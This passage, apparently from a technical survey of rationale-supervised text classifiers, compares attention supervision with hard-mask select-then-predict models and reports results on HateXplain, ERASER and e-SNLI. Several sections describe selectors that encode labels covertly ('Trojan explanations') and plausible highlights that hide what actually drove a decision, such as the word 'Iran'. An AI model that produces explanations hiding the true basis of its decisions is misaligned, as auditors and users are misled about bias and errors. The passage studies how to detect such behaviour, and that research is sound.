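Kamp and colleagues found one clear case of this in the task of deciding whether a sentence contains an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. When training and test sentences covered the same topics, highlights raised BERT's F1 by only 1 per cent, from a baseline of 0.81. When the test topics were new, highlights raised it by 14 per cent, from 0.69 to about 0.79, which closed most of the gap with familiar topics. Highlights did not help the other three models, whose average ratios on new topics were 0.93 for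 Pythia and 0.97 for both ModernBERT and GPT-Neo.

The gains on hate speech are very small. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) includes a test in which DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained on HateXplain and then classified tweets from another dataset, HatEval. With the chosen weight on the highlights, performance on HatEval rose by 0.47 per cent, while accuracy on HateXplain fell by 0.8 per cent. A different setting raised performance on HatEval by 1.32 per cent but lowered it on HateXplain by 3.64 per cent.

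Agreement with human highlights on text like the training data also doesn't seem to predict how well a classifier performs on other kinds of text. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports an experiment with classifiers trained on short excerpts from film reviews and tested on longer film reviews, Amazon product reviews and Yelp reviews. None of several measures of agreement with highlights on the excerpts correlated with performance on the other reviews. A developer who wants a classifier to work on new kinds of text therefore has to test it on them, even if its explanations closely match the highlights in the training domain.

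## Supervising soft attention weights compared with hard masks

Kamp and colleagues applied their highlight loss to attention weights, which set how much each word contributes to the vector a classifier uses to predict the label. This needs no separate selector or sampled masks, and the classifier still receives the whole text. However, the words with high weights may not be the ones the prediction depends on.

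### Turning highlights into target weights

Attention weights are positive and add up to 1, whereas a highlight is a row of ones and zeros, so researchers first have to convert one into the other. For hateful and offensive posts in HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Write each annotator's highlight as a row of ones and zeros.
2. Average the rows, so that each word has a score mᵢ, the share of annotators who marked it.
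3. Apply a softmax with temperature τ, which gives the target weight tᵢ = exp(mᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(mⱼ/τ).

In the invented post "You people are complete idiots", one annotator marks "complete idiots", another marks only "idiots", and a third marks "people" and "complete idiots". The table shows the resulting targets at two temperatures, along with three targets from other studies.

| Word | Marked by | Softmax, τ = 1 | Softmax, τ = 0.2 | Majority vote | Any annotator | Average, rescaled to total 1 |
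|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 of 3 | 0.124 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| people | 1 of 3 | 0.173 | 0.029 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 |
| are | 0 of 3 | 0.124 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| complete | 2 of 3 | 0.242 | 0.153 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| idiots | 3 of 3 | 0.337 | 0.808 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

At τ = 1, "idiots" gets less than three times the weight of "are", which nobody marked. In longer posts, unmarked words can take up even more of the total weight. If all three annotators mark the same 5 words of a 23-word post, the other 18 words still get 57 per cent of the target weight at τ = 1, but only 2 per cent at τ = 0.2. Mathew and colleagues added the temperature for this reason and tuned it on validation data. The two values of τ used here are only illustrations.

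Training then minimises

L = L(ŷ, y) − λ·Σᵢ tᵢ·ln aᵢ

where aᵢ is the model's own attention weight for word i. The second term is the cross-entropy between target and model. With τ = 0.2, a model that gives all five words a weight of 0.2 has a cross-entropy of 1.61, and one that matches the target exactly has 0.62. It cannot reach zero because the target itself is spread over several words. The best λ for classification was 100, so the attention term counted heavily. In BERT, the loss applies to the final layer's attention from a special token at the start of the text, whose vector the classifier uses for its prediction.

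Normal posts have no highlights, so Mathew and colleagues give every word the same target, 0.2 in a five-word post. The model therefore has to learn to concentrate its attention on particular words in abusive posts and spread it evenly across the words in normal ones. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses this procedure.

The averaging step treats all annotators as equally reliable. *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT* (2022) tried two alternatives, one that counts a word only if every annotator marked it and one that counts it if any annotator did. The strict version improved accuracy. The lenient version improved agreement with people but not accuracy. In Kamp and colleagues' tests, the lenient version usually predicted better, so the best choice seems to depend on the model.

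### What remains when a weight is zero

A network usually computes its attention-weighted sum after it has already combined information from different words. If hᵢ is the vector for word i at that point, the two designs are

- Attention: ŷ = pred(Σᵢ aᵢ·hᵢ), where each hᵢ depends on the whole text x
- Hard mask: ŷ = pred(z ⊙ x)

Setting the attention weight aⱼ to zero removes the vector hⱼ, but word j has already influenced the vectors of the other words. A hard mask with zⱼ = 0 removes the word before the predictor computes anything, so in a strict select-then-predict model, an unselected word can affect the prediction only by influencing which other words the selector picks.

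Suppose a review reads "The acting is hardly superb", and a classifier gives "superb" an attention weight of 1 and every other word 0. It can still correctly predict "negative", because the vector for "superb" may also contain information about "hardly". Someone who sees only "superb" highlighted would find the prediction confusing. With a hard mask, a predictor that received only the word "superb" would probably output "positive", and the reader could see why. DeYoung and colleagues think this mixing of information between words is probably why attention weights often fail as explanations.

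In BERT, the supervised weights are also a small part of the network. The standard version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head has its own set of weights, so when the loss applies to one head, the other 143 can still attend to any word.

Attention is easier to train, however. The weights change smoothly with the network's parameters, so the label loss gives usable gradients without the sampling or approximation that a hard mask needs. Attention also cannot select nothing, because the weights must add up to 1, though it can still fail by spreading the weight almost evenly across the input.

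### Attention that nobody has supervised

ERASER shows how informative attention is before it is trained on highlights. DeYoung and colleagues ran BERT and then an LSTM over the full text, and combined the resulting vectors with attention. They describe no highlight loss for this model. They also scored words with LIME, which repeatedly changes the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the prediction. Each cell below gives the results for attention, LIME and random word scores, in that order. Lower sufficiency is better.

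| Dataset | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 / 0.280 / 0.259 | 0.129 / 0.187 / 0.058 | 0.097 / 0.093 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.235 / 0.291 / 0.244 | 0.037 / 0.212 / 0.034 | 0.122 / 0.014 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 / 0.208 / 0.186 | 0.036 / 0.213 / 0.029 | 0.052 / −0.079 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 / 0.544 / 0.594 | 0.080 / 0.223 / 0.072 | 0.217 / 0.143 / 0.224 |
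| e-SNLI | 0.395 / 0.513 / 0.357 | 0.105 / 0.437 / 0.081 | 0.583 / 0.389 / 0.487 |

On film reviews, attention agrees with people much better than LIME does, but removing attention's top words changes the prediction less, so its comprehensiveness is lower. MultiRC and CoS-E show the same pattern. On FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME is better on every measure, and on FEVER attention agrees with people slightly less than random scores do. Attention's comprehensiveness is close to chance everywhere except on film reviews. LIME has a built-in advantage because it chooses words by altering the input, which is also how both faithfulness scores are computed, but that doesn't explain why attention is so close to random.

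On the two datasets with the longest texts, attention's unusually high AUPRC probably comes from almost uniform weights, not from finding the evidence well. Attention gets 0.506 on Evidence Inference, where random scores and LIME both get 0.014, and 0.525 on BoolQ, where random scores get 0.074 and LIME gets 0.073. If every word has the same weight, the precision-recall curve has only two points, and the area under a straight line between them is (1 + h)/2, where h is the share of text that people highlighted. This gives 0.507 for Evidence Inference, where h is about 1.3 per cent, and 0.533 for BoolQ, where h is about 6.6 per cent, both close to what attention gets. Almost uniform weights would also explain why attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002 on Evidence Inference and 0.010 on BoolQ.

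### Supervision can make attention faithful, but does not always

*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) tests whether training on human highlights can correct a model's attention. The classifier takes a sentence with two marked entities and predicts how one regards or affects the other. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the effect is negative and the highlighted word is "hurt". The model attended to "Medicare" before training on highlights and to "hurt" afterwards.

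The target attention spreads the weight evenly over the highlighted words, or over the entire sentence if the entities have no relation. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target to the model's attention. For a fixed target, this differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so both losses train the model the same way.

Zhong and colleagues used two datasets. GFBF (Good-For Bad-For) covers cases where one entity helps or harms another, with highlights averaging less than two words. MPQA covers opinions in news text, with highlights averaging more than four words. For pairs known to have a relation, supervising attention raised accuracy from 80.4 to 88.7 per cent on GFBF and from 62.4 to 68.7 per cent on MPQA. A version trained to predict the highlights as a side task, without a loss on its attention, reached only 85.1 and 63.0 per cent, so changing the attention itself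 seems to have helped.

To measure faithfulness, they replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and found the word whose replacement reduced the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, in descending order of attention weight, to find it. The placeholder disrupted this model less than it would most models, because training had replaced 6 per cent of words with it at random.

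On GFBF, the count for correct predictions fell from 8.46 words to 2.02. The attention weight on words ranked above the influential one fell from 0.78 to 0.10. Random attention would average 0.5, so the unsupervised attention had been systematically wrong, and training on highlights corrected it.

On MPQA, supervised attention looked more convincing to people than unsupervised attention but did not show what the model relied on. People preferred the supervised attention in 34.7 per cent of comparisons and the unsupervised attention in 18.0 per cent, with the rest tied. They judged the supervised weights sensible 93.3 per cent of the time. But finding the influential word took almost 17 checks, and the words ranked above it held 0.688 of the weight, which is worse than chance.

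Zhong and colleagues suspect the longer highlights are the cause. In "dissatisfaction over", the model may need only the first word, but the target gives both words equal weight. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two datasets also differ in subject, size and labels. Their recommendation to highlight only the few words that determine the sentiment also conflicts with the case for exhaustive highlights, which help a selector recover redundant evidence.

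### What judges preferred

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to directly compare explanations from two convolutional networks trained on film reviews. The networks differed only in how they learned to weight sentences. One learned its weights from labels alone. The other learned from human highlights to estimate the probability that an annotator would highlight a sentence, and used that probability as the sentence's weight.

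Both networks compute each sentence's vector separately and then add up the weighted vectors. Information mixes within sentences but not between them, so a sentence with a weight of exactly zero would contribute nothing to the sum. This makes the design much closer to a hard mask than BERT's attention is, although many sentences with small weights can still make a significant contribution together.

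The supervised network classified 90.0 per cent of 200 test reviews correctly and the unsupervised one 88.5 per cent, a difference of three reviews. Strout and colleagues had picked the best of several training runs for each network. They then took the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly and showed workers two copies of each, one with the supervised network's three highest-weighted sentences highlighted and the other with the unsupervised network's. The workers chose the copy whose highlights better supported the label.

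| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised and unsupervised attention | 43.5% | 20.5% | 36.1% |
| unsupervised attention and random sentences | 57.2% | 15.7% | 27.1% |

The unsupervised network often picked sentences about the plot. For a positive review of a film set in New York society, its top sentence was about the limits society places on the hero, while the supervised network picked one calling the performances "absolutely breathtaking". The preference is clear, but it concerns plausibility. Strout and colleagues did not test whether the chosen sentences influenced the networks more than other sentences did.

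They also noticed that, in the few reviews both networks got wrong, the supervised network tended to pick sentences that supported its mistake, while the unsupervised one picked more that supported the correct label. The unsupervised network's less convincing explanations might therefore have been more useful to someone checking for errors, but the sample was too small to settle this.

### Accuracy and fairness on hate speech

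The most complete measurements of supervised attention come from hate speech research. Mathew and colleagues trained a recurrent network and BERT with and without the attention loss. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) introduced Supervised Rational Attention (SRA), which trains one attention head of BERT on majority-vote highlights.

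SRA rescales the head's weights to sum to 1 and minimises their mean squared difference from the mask of ones and zeros. In the invented post, the majority mask marks "complete" and "idiots". Equal attention to all five words gives a loss of 0.28. The lowest possible loss is 0.10, which occurs when each marked word has a weight of 0.5. Unlike Mathew and colleagues, Eilertsen and colleagues apply no attention loss to normal posts. They set the strength of the loss with a parameter α, which is 10 in their main results.

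Both papers measure fairness with three scores. Each is the chance that the model ranks a random abusive post above a random normal one, for different sets of posts:

- The subgroup score uses only posts that mention a given community.
- The false-alarm score compares normal posts that mention the community with abusive posts that do not.
- The missed-abuse score compares abusive posts that mention the community with normal posts that do not.

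The papers average each score over ten communities, giving extra weight to the worst results. Higher scores are better. In the table, the fairness column lists the three scores in this order, and all agreement and faithfulness scores use attention weights as the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.621 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 | 0.653 / 0.662 / 0.668 |
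| Recurrent network, with highlights | 0.629 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 | 0.691 / 0.636 / 0.674 |
| BERT, labels only | 0.690 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 | 0.762 / 0.709 / 0.757 |
| BERT, with highlights | 0.698 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 | 0.807 / 0.745 / 0.763 |
| SRA, α = 0 | 0.684 | 0.122 | – | – | – | 0.717 / 0.717 / 0.817 |
| SRA, α = 10 | 0.696 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 | 0.714 / 0.718 / 0.835 |

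Training on highlights raised accuracy by about one point in all three cases. In the experiments by Mathew and colleagues, it improved five of the six fairness scores, all but the recurrent network's false-alarm score. Agreement between the model's attention and the human highlights increased a lot for the recurrent network but fell for BERT.

Supervising BERT's final layer does not seem to explain this failure, since Eilertsen and colleagues tried supervising different layers and reached a token F1 of 0.649 with the last one. The cause may be the softmax target, the flat target for normal posts, or the value of λ, which Mathew and colleagues tuned for classification performance.

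Eilertsen and colleagues describe SRA's agreement as 2.4 times better than the baselines, based on an IOU F1 of 0.539 against 0.222 for the supervised recurrent network. This comparison is weak evidence because plain BERT attention has a token F1 of 0.497 in one paper and 0.122 in the other, so the two papers must extract or score rationales differently. On AUPRC, SRA is slightly below the plain BERT of Mathew and colleagues. The large change within SRA is stronger evidence. Its IOU F1 rose from 0.019 with no supervision to about 0.54 at α = 10.

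The same caution applies to fairness. SRA's subgroup score was 0.714, compared with 0.717 without any supervision and 0.716 with α = 100, so highlights barely changed its fairness. The gap between SRA and the earlier supervised BERT, which scored 0.807, must come from other differences between the two experiments, although Eilertsen and colleagues present it as a trade-off.

The effect on faithfulness is harder to judge, because the tables that vary α do not report faithfulness. On the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, SRA can be compared with LIME explanations of the same type of language model, BERTimbau. SRA agreed better with people, with a token F1 of 0.745 against 0.670, but its comprehensiveness was lower, at 0.454 against 0.909. The LIME scores come from another study's model and a sample of offensive comments, so the exact gap is uncertain. Still, the comparison does not support the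 suggestion by Eilertsen and colleagues that explanations added after training are less likely to reflect the model's decision process.

Eilertsen and colleagues supervised each of the 12 attention heads in one layer in turn. Token F1 was always between 0.648 and 0.657, and task F1 stayed between 0.665 and 0.685. They take this as a sign of robustness. It may also mean that almost any head can learn to reproduce human highlights while the rest of the network classifies much as before. DeYoung and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers deliberately trained models to have misleading attention.

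One test post, labelled hate speech, compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop. SRA shifted the model's attention to the words that annotators had marked, including "refugees" and "rabid". The predicted probability of hate speech rose from 7 to 39 per cent, so the training seems to have influenced the prediction, but the model still wrongly chose "offensive".

Masked Rationale Prediction, by Kim, Lee and Sohn, uses highlights differently and had the best accuracy in the comparison by Eilertsen and colleagues. It first trains BERT to fill in hidden parts of the highlights and then trains it on labels, without any loss on attention. Its accuracy was 0.704 and its fairness scores were 0.815, 0.748 and 0.854, but its attention had a token F1 of only 0.504. Highlights can therefore help a classifier even if its attention does not closely match them.

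### Targets that keep disagreement

A majority vote would remove the third annotator's highlight of "people" from the invented post. *Disagreeing Rationales* retrained SRA with targets that preserve such differences. Its "soft" version averages the annotators' highlights, rescales them to total 1, and replaces the majority label with the proportions of annotators who chose each label. "Hard" and "soft" in that paper describe these targets, and all the SRA models still read the full text.

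| Language and target | Accuracy | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, majority vote | 0.696 | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| English, any annotator | 0.674 | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.428 | −0.031 |
| English, average | 0.684 | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.406 | −0.033 |
| Portuguese, majority vote | 0.904 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 | 0.454 | −0.036 |
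| Portuguese, any annotator | 0.897 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.259 | 0.080 |
| Portuguese, average | 0.909 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 | 0.388 | 0.040 |

*Disagreeing Rationales* concludes that softer targets generally work better. The table only partly supports this for SRA. In English, the average target improved token F1 and AUPRC but slightly lowered accuracy. In Portuguese, where the two expert annotators agreed more often, it raised accuracy by half a point but worsened agreement and faithfulness on every measure shown. The new models used one fixed random seed, so small differences may be noise.

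The soft version predicted the distribution of annotators' labels better. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between predicted and actual label proportions, where lower is better, fell from 0.180 to 0.120 in English and from 0.061 to 0.048 in Portuguese. Because the soft version changed both the labels and the highlights, the improvement may come entirely from the labels.

One result is a reason to treat the scores with caution. The highest English IOU F1 for any SRA target, 0.557, came from a mask that the paper describes only as randomly sampled tokens. If the tokens were sampled from the whole post, a model trained on that mask should not match human highlights better than one trained on the annotators' majority vote.

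### Blending a selector with attention

CHARM, the model in *Less Is Moral*, is built on the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B. It blends a trained selector's output with ordinary attention, and a learned weight α (unrelated to the α in SRA) sets the selector's share. Training penalises the selector for differences between neighbouring words' probabilities, which favours unbroken phrases.

If α is 0.5 and a word has a base weight of 0.20 and a selector weight of 0, its final weight is 0.10. The selector has halved the word's influence without removing it. Even if α were 1, making the final weight 0, other words' vectors could still carry information from the word.

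| CHARM on MFTCXplain | IOU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| without highlight supervision | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| with highlight supervision | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

Both agreement and faithfulness improved greatly, a better result than Zhong and colleagues got on MPQA. One likely reason is that the selector's output directly changes the weights that CHARM uses to combine the word vectors, whereas SRA's supervised head is one of many. However, the version without highlights is a weak baseline, since its selector presumably had little other training signal for what counts as evidence.

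In *Less Is Moral*, training with highlights raised classification F1 from 0.42 to 0.47 on the detailed labels of MFTCXplain, from 0.68 to 0.72 on a set of tweets, and from 0.60 to 0.67 on a set of 132 short moral scenarios. But the area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on a decision threshold, rose by no more than 0.01 on any dataset. The model ranked texts almost equally well without highlights, so much of the F1 gain may come from where the decision thresholds were set. The paper reports no fairness scores.

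### Comparing both designs on the same encoder

None of these studies trains both a hard mask and attention weights on the same highlights with the same encoder. Carton and colleagues came closest by comparing hard masks with importance embeddings, which are not attention weights.

ERASER allows a partial comparison of soft attention and hard masks. DeYoung and colleagues describe their attention model as essentially the predictor from their joint select-then-predict model, applied to the full text. On four datasets both models used BERT, so the main differences are the joint model's hard mask and accompanying highlight loss.

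| Dataset | Hard mask, with highlights | Attention over the full text, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 0.914 | 0.970 |
| e-SNLI | 0.917 | 0.960 |
| CoS-E | 0.477 | 0.487 |
| MultiRC | 0.655 | 0.655 |

The hard mask lowered task scores by between zero and 5.6 points. The highlight loss probably didn't cause this drop, because adding it barely changed the joint model's task scores. Keeping the full text therefore seems to protect accuracy on some tasks, even without supervising attention.

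It remains unclear whether supervised attention or hard masks agree more closely with human highlights. DeYoung and colleagues report token F1 for hard masks and AUPRC for attention, and one cannot be converted into the other. A fair test would train both designs on the same highlights and calculate AUPRC from both the selector's probabilities and the attention weights. It would also have to vary which attention head and layer are supervised, because a single head easily learns to match human highlights.

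Only a hard mask guarantees that the prediction makes no direct use of the unselected text. This follows from where each design removes information, so it needs no experiment. A developer who must rule out such use therefore needs a hard mask, and may have to accept lower accuracy and more difficult training. For a developer who mainly wants to show readers sensible evidence, supervised attention is easier to add to an existing classifier, but only a separate faithfulness test can show whether the prediction depends on the highlighted words.

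## What the select-then-predict guarantee covers when the selector imitates people

Because a hard mask keeps unselected text away from the predictor, researchers often treat the selection as an explanation that needs no further test. The argument has three steps:

1. The predictor receives only the selected words.
2. So the label depends on the text only through the selection.
3. So the selection explains the decision.

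The first step holds for every strict select-then-predict model. Jain and colleagues state their guarantee for FRESH at this level, saying that its selections are faithful "with respect to" the predictor, however complex the predictor is. The other two steps concern the whole model, including the selector, which reads the full input.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the whole model as

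ŷ = pred(sel(x) ⊙ x)

The full text x appears twice, as the source of the selected words and as the selector's input. The second step is therefore true only in the narrow sense that two texts with the same selected words in the same places get the same label. An unselected word can still change the label by changing which words the selector picks.

The third step does not follow from the second alone. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which an ordinary classifier first predicts the sentiment of the full text. The selector then passes on the first word if that prediction is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and the predictor learns to tell the two cases apart. For the invented film review, the selection is "The". The predictor receives nothing else and can match the classifier's accuracy, but "The"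 does not explain why the review is positive.

Zheng and colleagues then make the hidden classifier harder to detect by having the selector pick the three most positive or the three most negative words, depending on the classifier's prediction. Readers would find these selections sensible but still know nothing about how the classifier reached its prediction. A flexible selector could learn to do the same job inside one network, without anyone building the classifier on purpose.

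Training on human highlights works against the first trick, because the highlight loss penalises a selector for picking "The". It doesn't protect against the second, because annotators mark sentiment words.

### A negative label and the word "Iran"

Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a fictional film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The model's selector has learned to copy human highlights, and the model wrongly labels the review negative. In the training data, "Iran" predicts a negative label more strongly than "disappointed", because people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would turn the prediction positive. But annotators avoid marking "Iran" because it is embarrassing to give a country as a reason for disliking a film. The selector can therefore keep both the label loss and the highlight loss low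 by using "Iran" to determine the label and passing "disappointed" to the predictor.

| | Receives | Can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Selector | the whole review | "Iran", every other word, and the habits of annotators |
| Predictor | "disappointed" | the word, and the fact that the selector picked it |
| Reader | "disappointed" and the label | the word's ordinary meaning |

Suppose 100 training reviews contain "disappointed" and 60 of them are negative. The selector uses the other words in each review to classify 50 of the 100 as negative, 45 of them correctly, and it selects "disappointed" only in those 50. The predictor then learns that a review is 90 per cent likely to be negative when "disappointed" is selected. Only 60 per cent of the reviews containing the word are negative, so the predictor benefits from text that it never received.

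A reader would conclude that the model gave too much weight to "disappointed". A developer might then collect more reviews that contain "not disappointed", which would leave the association with Iran intact. An auditor looking for bias against countries would find no sign of it in the selections. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that pursuing plausibility in explanations is an ethical issue, because it can make a prejudiced decision look like an innocent mistake. They did not train such a model, so the example shows that the incentive exists, but not how often it affects a selector's choices.

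The selected word can be a good reason for the label. In their second example, a long product review calls a book holder sturdy but complains about its price and loose clamps. One fictional selector passes on only the word "nice", and another passes on a summary of the review. Both models predict "positive". "Nice" is evidence for that label, but the first selector must already have weighed the praise against the complaints to choose it. The word also doesn't help resolve a customer's dispute about whether sturdiness mattered.

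Jacovi and Goldberg call a selector that steers the predictor in this way a dominant selector. They use "Trojan explanation" for a selection that encodes the label through something readers would not expect, such as its length or position in the text. In both cases, they argue, the selector makes a hidden prediction first, so select-then-predict becomes "predict-select-predict".

### What the mask alone gives away

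To find out whether real selections carry such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg had a separate classifier predict the decisions of trained select-then-predict models from their masks alone, without the text. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | Chance | Jointly trained mask | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 50.0 | 69.1 | 54.2 |
| SST-2 film excerpts | 50.0 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
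| Elec product reviews | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| AG News topics | 25.0 | 41.4 | 35.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

On IMDb, the classifier predicted the jointly trained model's decisions from its masks more than two thirds of the time, but did little better than chance with masks from FRESH. In a second test, the classifier received only the length of the selected text and counts of its punctuation marks and capital letters. It correctly predicted 57.8 per cent of the joint model's decisions on IMDb, compared with 51.2 per cent when the counts came from the full text.

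These results do not prove that the predictors used the signals, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. Enthusiastic reviewers may put their verdicts in different places from disappointed ones, so the position of a selection would reveal something about the label even if the selector wasn't signaling it. The chance figures also assume that a model outputs every label equally often. None of these selectors trained on human highlights, so the experiment shows that a mask can encode the decision, but not how often this happens with supervised selectors.

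Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training can favour this outcome. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels, a jointly trained selector with a length penalty does best by selecting at most one feature, whose position encodes the label for the predictor. In their experiment with images of handwritten digits, one jointly trained model reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from one pixel per image. An independently trained evaluator given the same pixels reached 11.4 per cent, barely above chance for ten digits.

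A strong enough highlight loss rules out that solution, because a selector that picks one word per text misses most of what annotators marked. But the same loss creates another risk when the form of the human highlights depends on the label.

### Highlights made by someone who knew the answer

An annotator who knows the label can reveal it by how they mark the text. Carton and colleagues call this label leakage. Their example is e-SNLI, where the rules allowed annotators to mark premise words for a contradiction but not for a neutral pair. The selector isn't given the label that determines which rule applies, so to copy the annotators exactly, it must infer the label before it selects anything.

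*LIREx* (2020) deals with this openly by giving its highlight model a label along with the two sentences. The highlights for the same hypothesis then vary with the label. In a hypothesis about playing a guitar on a stage, the model highlights "playing" for entailment, "stage" for neutral and "guitar" for contradiction. When the text contained no obvious words to support the given label, the model tended to highlight the words for the correct label instead. A highlight model can therefore infer the correct label from the text even when it is given a different one.

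The main evidence that e-SNLI's highlights leak the label comes from Carton and colleagues, who trained BERT on both highlighted and full texts. This model was nearly perfect on the highlighted words alone, while ordinary BERT was about ten points less accurate on the full sentences. The full sentences contain every highlighted word, so the extra accuracy must come either from the annotator's choice of words or from the removal of distracting ones. Distraction is a weaker explanation here than on MultiRC because e-SNLI texts are so short.

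Accuracy was also nearly the same whether Carton and colleagues deleted the unmarked words or replaced them with placeholders. Deletion removes most information about where the marked words stood in a sentence. But if the model could still distinguish the premise from the hypothesis, it could detect whether any premise words were left, which is enough to use the neutral rule.

Other explanations partly account for the result. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found that a simple classifier could label about 67 per cent of the underlying sentence pairs from the hypothesis alone, because the people who wrote the hypotheses used negation and vague wording more for some labels than for others. Such clues could help a model that sees only a highlight. But the full sentences contain these clues too, so the clues explain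 a high starting point better than they explain the rise to nearly 100 per cent.

BERT did much worse on the highlights before it had trained on any. Kamp and colleagues also found a large difference between BERT and three other models in how well e-SNLI highlights preserved their confidence. Some of the improvement is therefore probably due to BERT getting used to reading fragments.

An annotator can also reveal the label through the meaning of the highlighted words. Someone who knows that two sentences contradict each other will highlight the pair of words that clash, and so will have already done much of the classification. Jacovi and Goldberg's test could separate this from leakage through form. If a classifier received only the masks of the human highlights and still predicted the e-SNLI labels well, the words could not explain its accuracy.

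If a selector learns the annotators' code, its mistakes become hard to notice. Suppose it mistakes a contradiction for a neutral pair. It marks words only in the hypothesis, the predictor outputs "neutral", and the reader sees a highlight typical of neutral pairs.

The risk differs between datasets. In HateXplain, normal posts have no highlight, so the presence of one is enough to show that the majority considered the post abusive. In ERASER's version of MultiRC, all answer options for a question have the same highlight, whether true or false. The highlight's form therefore gives almost no information about whether a particular option is correct, and BERT's higher accuracy on MultiRC highlights is unlikely to come from this kind of leakage.

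### Training the two parts separately

One way to keep the selector and predictor from developing a shared code is to train them separately, as FRESH does. The selector then gets no reward for signaling to the predictor, which may be why FRESH's masks revealed less about the label on most datasets. But the predictor still trains on the selector's choices and can learn any pattern in them.

Separate training offers little protection in ERASER's supervised pipeline, where both networks learn from the same human highlights. If the highlights leak the label, both networks learn the same way of encoding it from the annotators.

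Jethani and colleagues go further with REAL-X. Its predictor trains on random parts of the input, with each feature kept half the time, so it cannot learn what the selector's choices mean. In the invented example, such a predictor would give "disappointed" its true 60 per cent. On the digit images, the independent evaluator reached 86.7 per cent accuracy using REAL-X's selections. Two radiologists who compared four methods on chest X-rays ranked REAL-X's selections best.

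Using random parts removes the code, but the selector's choice of evidence can still depend on information it does not pass on. At 60 per cent, "disappointed" still produces a negative label, whereas "interesting" would probably have produced a positive one. If the selector picked "disappointed" over "interesting" because of "Iran", then "Iran" still determined the label.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, observed something similar in REAL-X itself. They built images from two coloured patches and two animal pictures, and a colour determined which picture supplied the label. When REAL-X was allowed to select one patch, it always selected the relevant picture and left out the colour that had made it relevant.

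They found the same omission in text. One of their artificial reviews reads "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They asked the language model Llama 3 for the sentiment about the film and all the words behind its choice. It gave "hollow" in the first case and "resplendent" in the second. For more than 70 per cent of the data, it left out the sentence that determined which adjective counted. Human annotators might well do the same, since the adjective feels like the reason, and a selector trained on their highlights would then learn to omit that sentence too.

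In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) propose a different structure. The model solves the task from each candidate sentence separately and learns to give high scores to the sentences from which it did best. Human highlights can supervise the scores. Because every sentence has its own prediction, a sceptical reader could compare the prediction from the chosen sentence with the others. The method would not help with "Iran" and "disappointed", because it scores whole sentences and both words are in the same one.

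### Changing words outside the selection

A developer can also look for hidden influences by editing the unselected text. In a strict model, such an edit can affect the label only by changing the selection. If replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes both the selection and the label, although "Iran" was never selected, then the word had an influence that the selection didn't show. The edited review is still natural English, unlike the odd fragments that deletion produces, but the test works only if someone suspects the right word.

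Zheng and colleagues ran a broader version on SST, with two models that had not been trained on highlights. They replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives with words of similar meaning, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only cases where the predicted label stayed the same. The selection changed after 34 per cent of replacements in one model and 23 per cent in the other. In the first model, about 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced.

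They then showed graduate students with machine-learning knowledge ten of a model's selections and asked them to match further selections to the original or edited sentence. The students got 45 of 80 right, when guessing would give 40. These results show that people could not work out from examples why a selector picked one word over another, so they would have struggled to tell a proper reason from an improper one. The results do not reveal hidden decisions, since the predicted labels had not changed.

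### Predicting before selecting

Jacovi and Goldberg's own remedy is to reverse the order. In predict-select-verify, the predictor labels the full text first. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same label, and the system checks that they do:

1. ŷ = pred(x)
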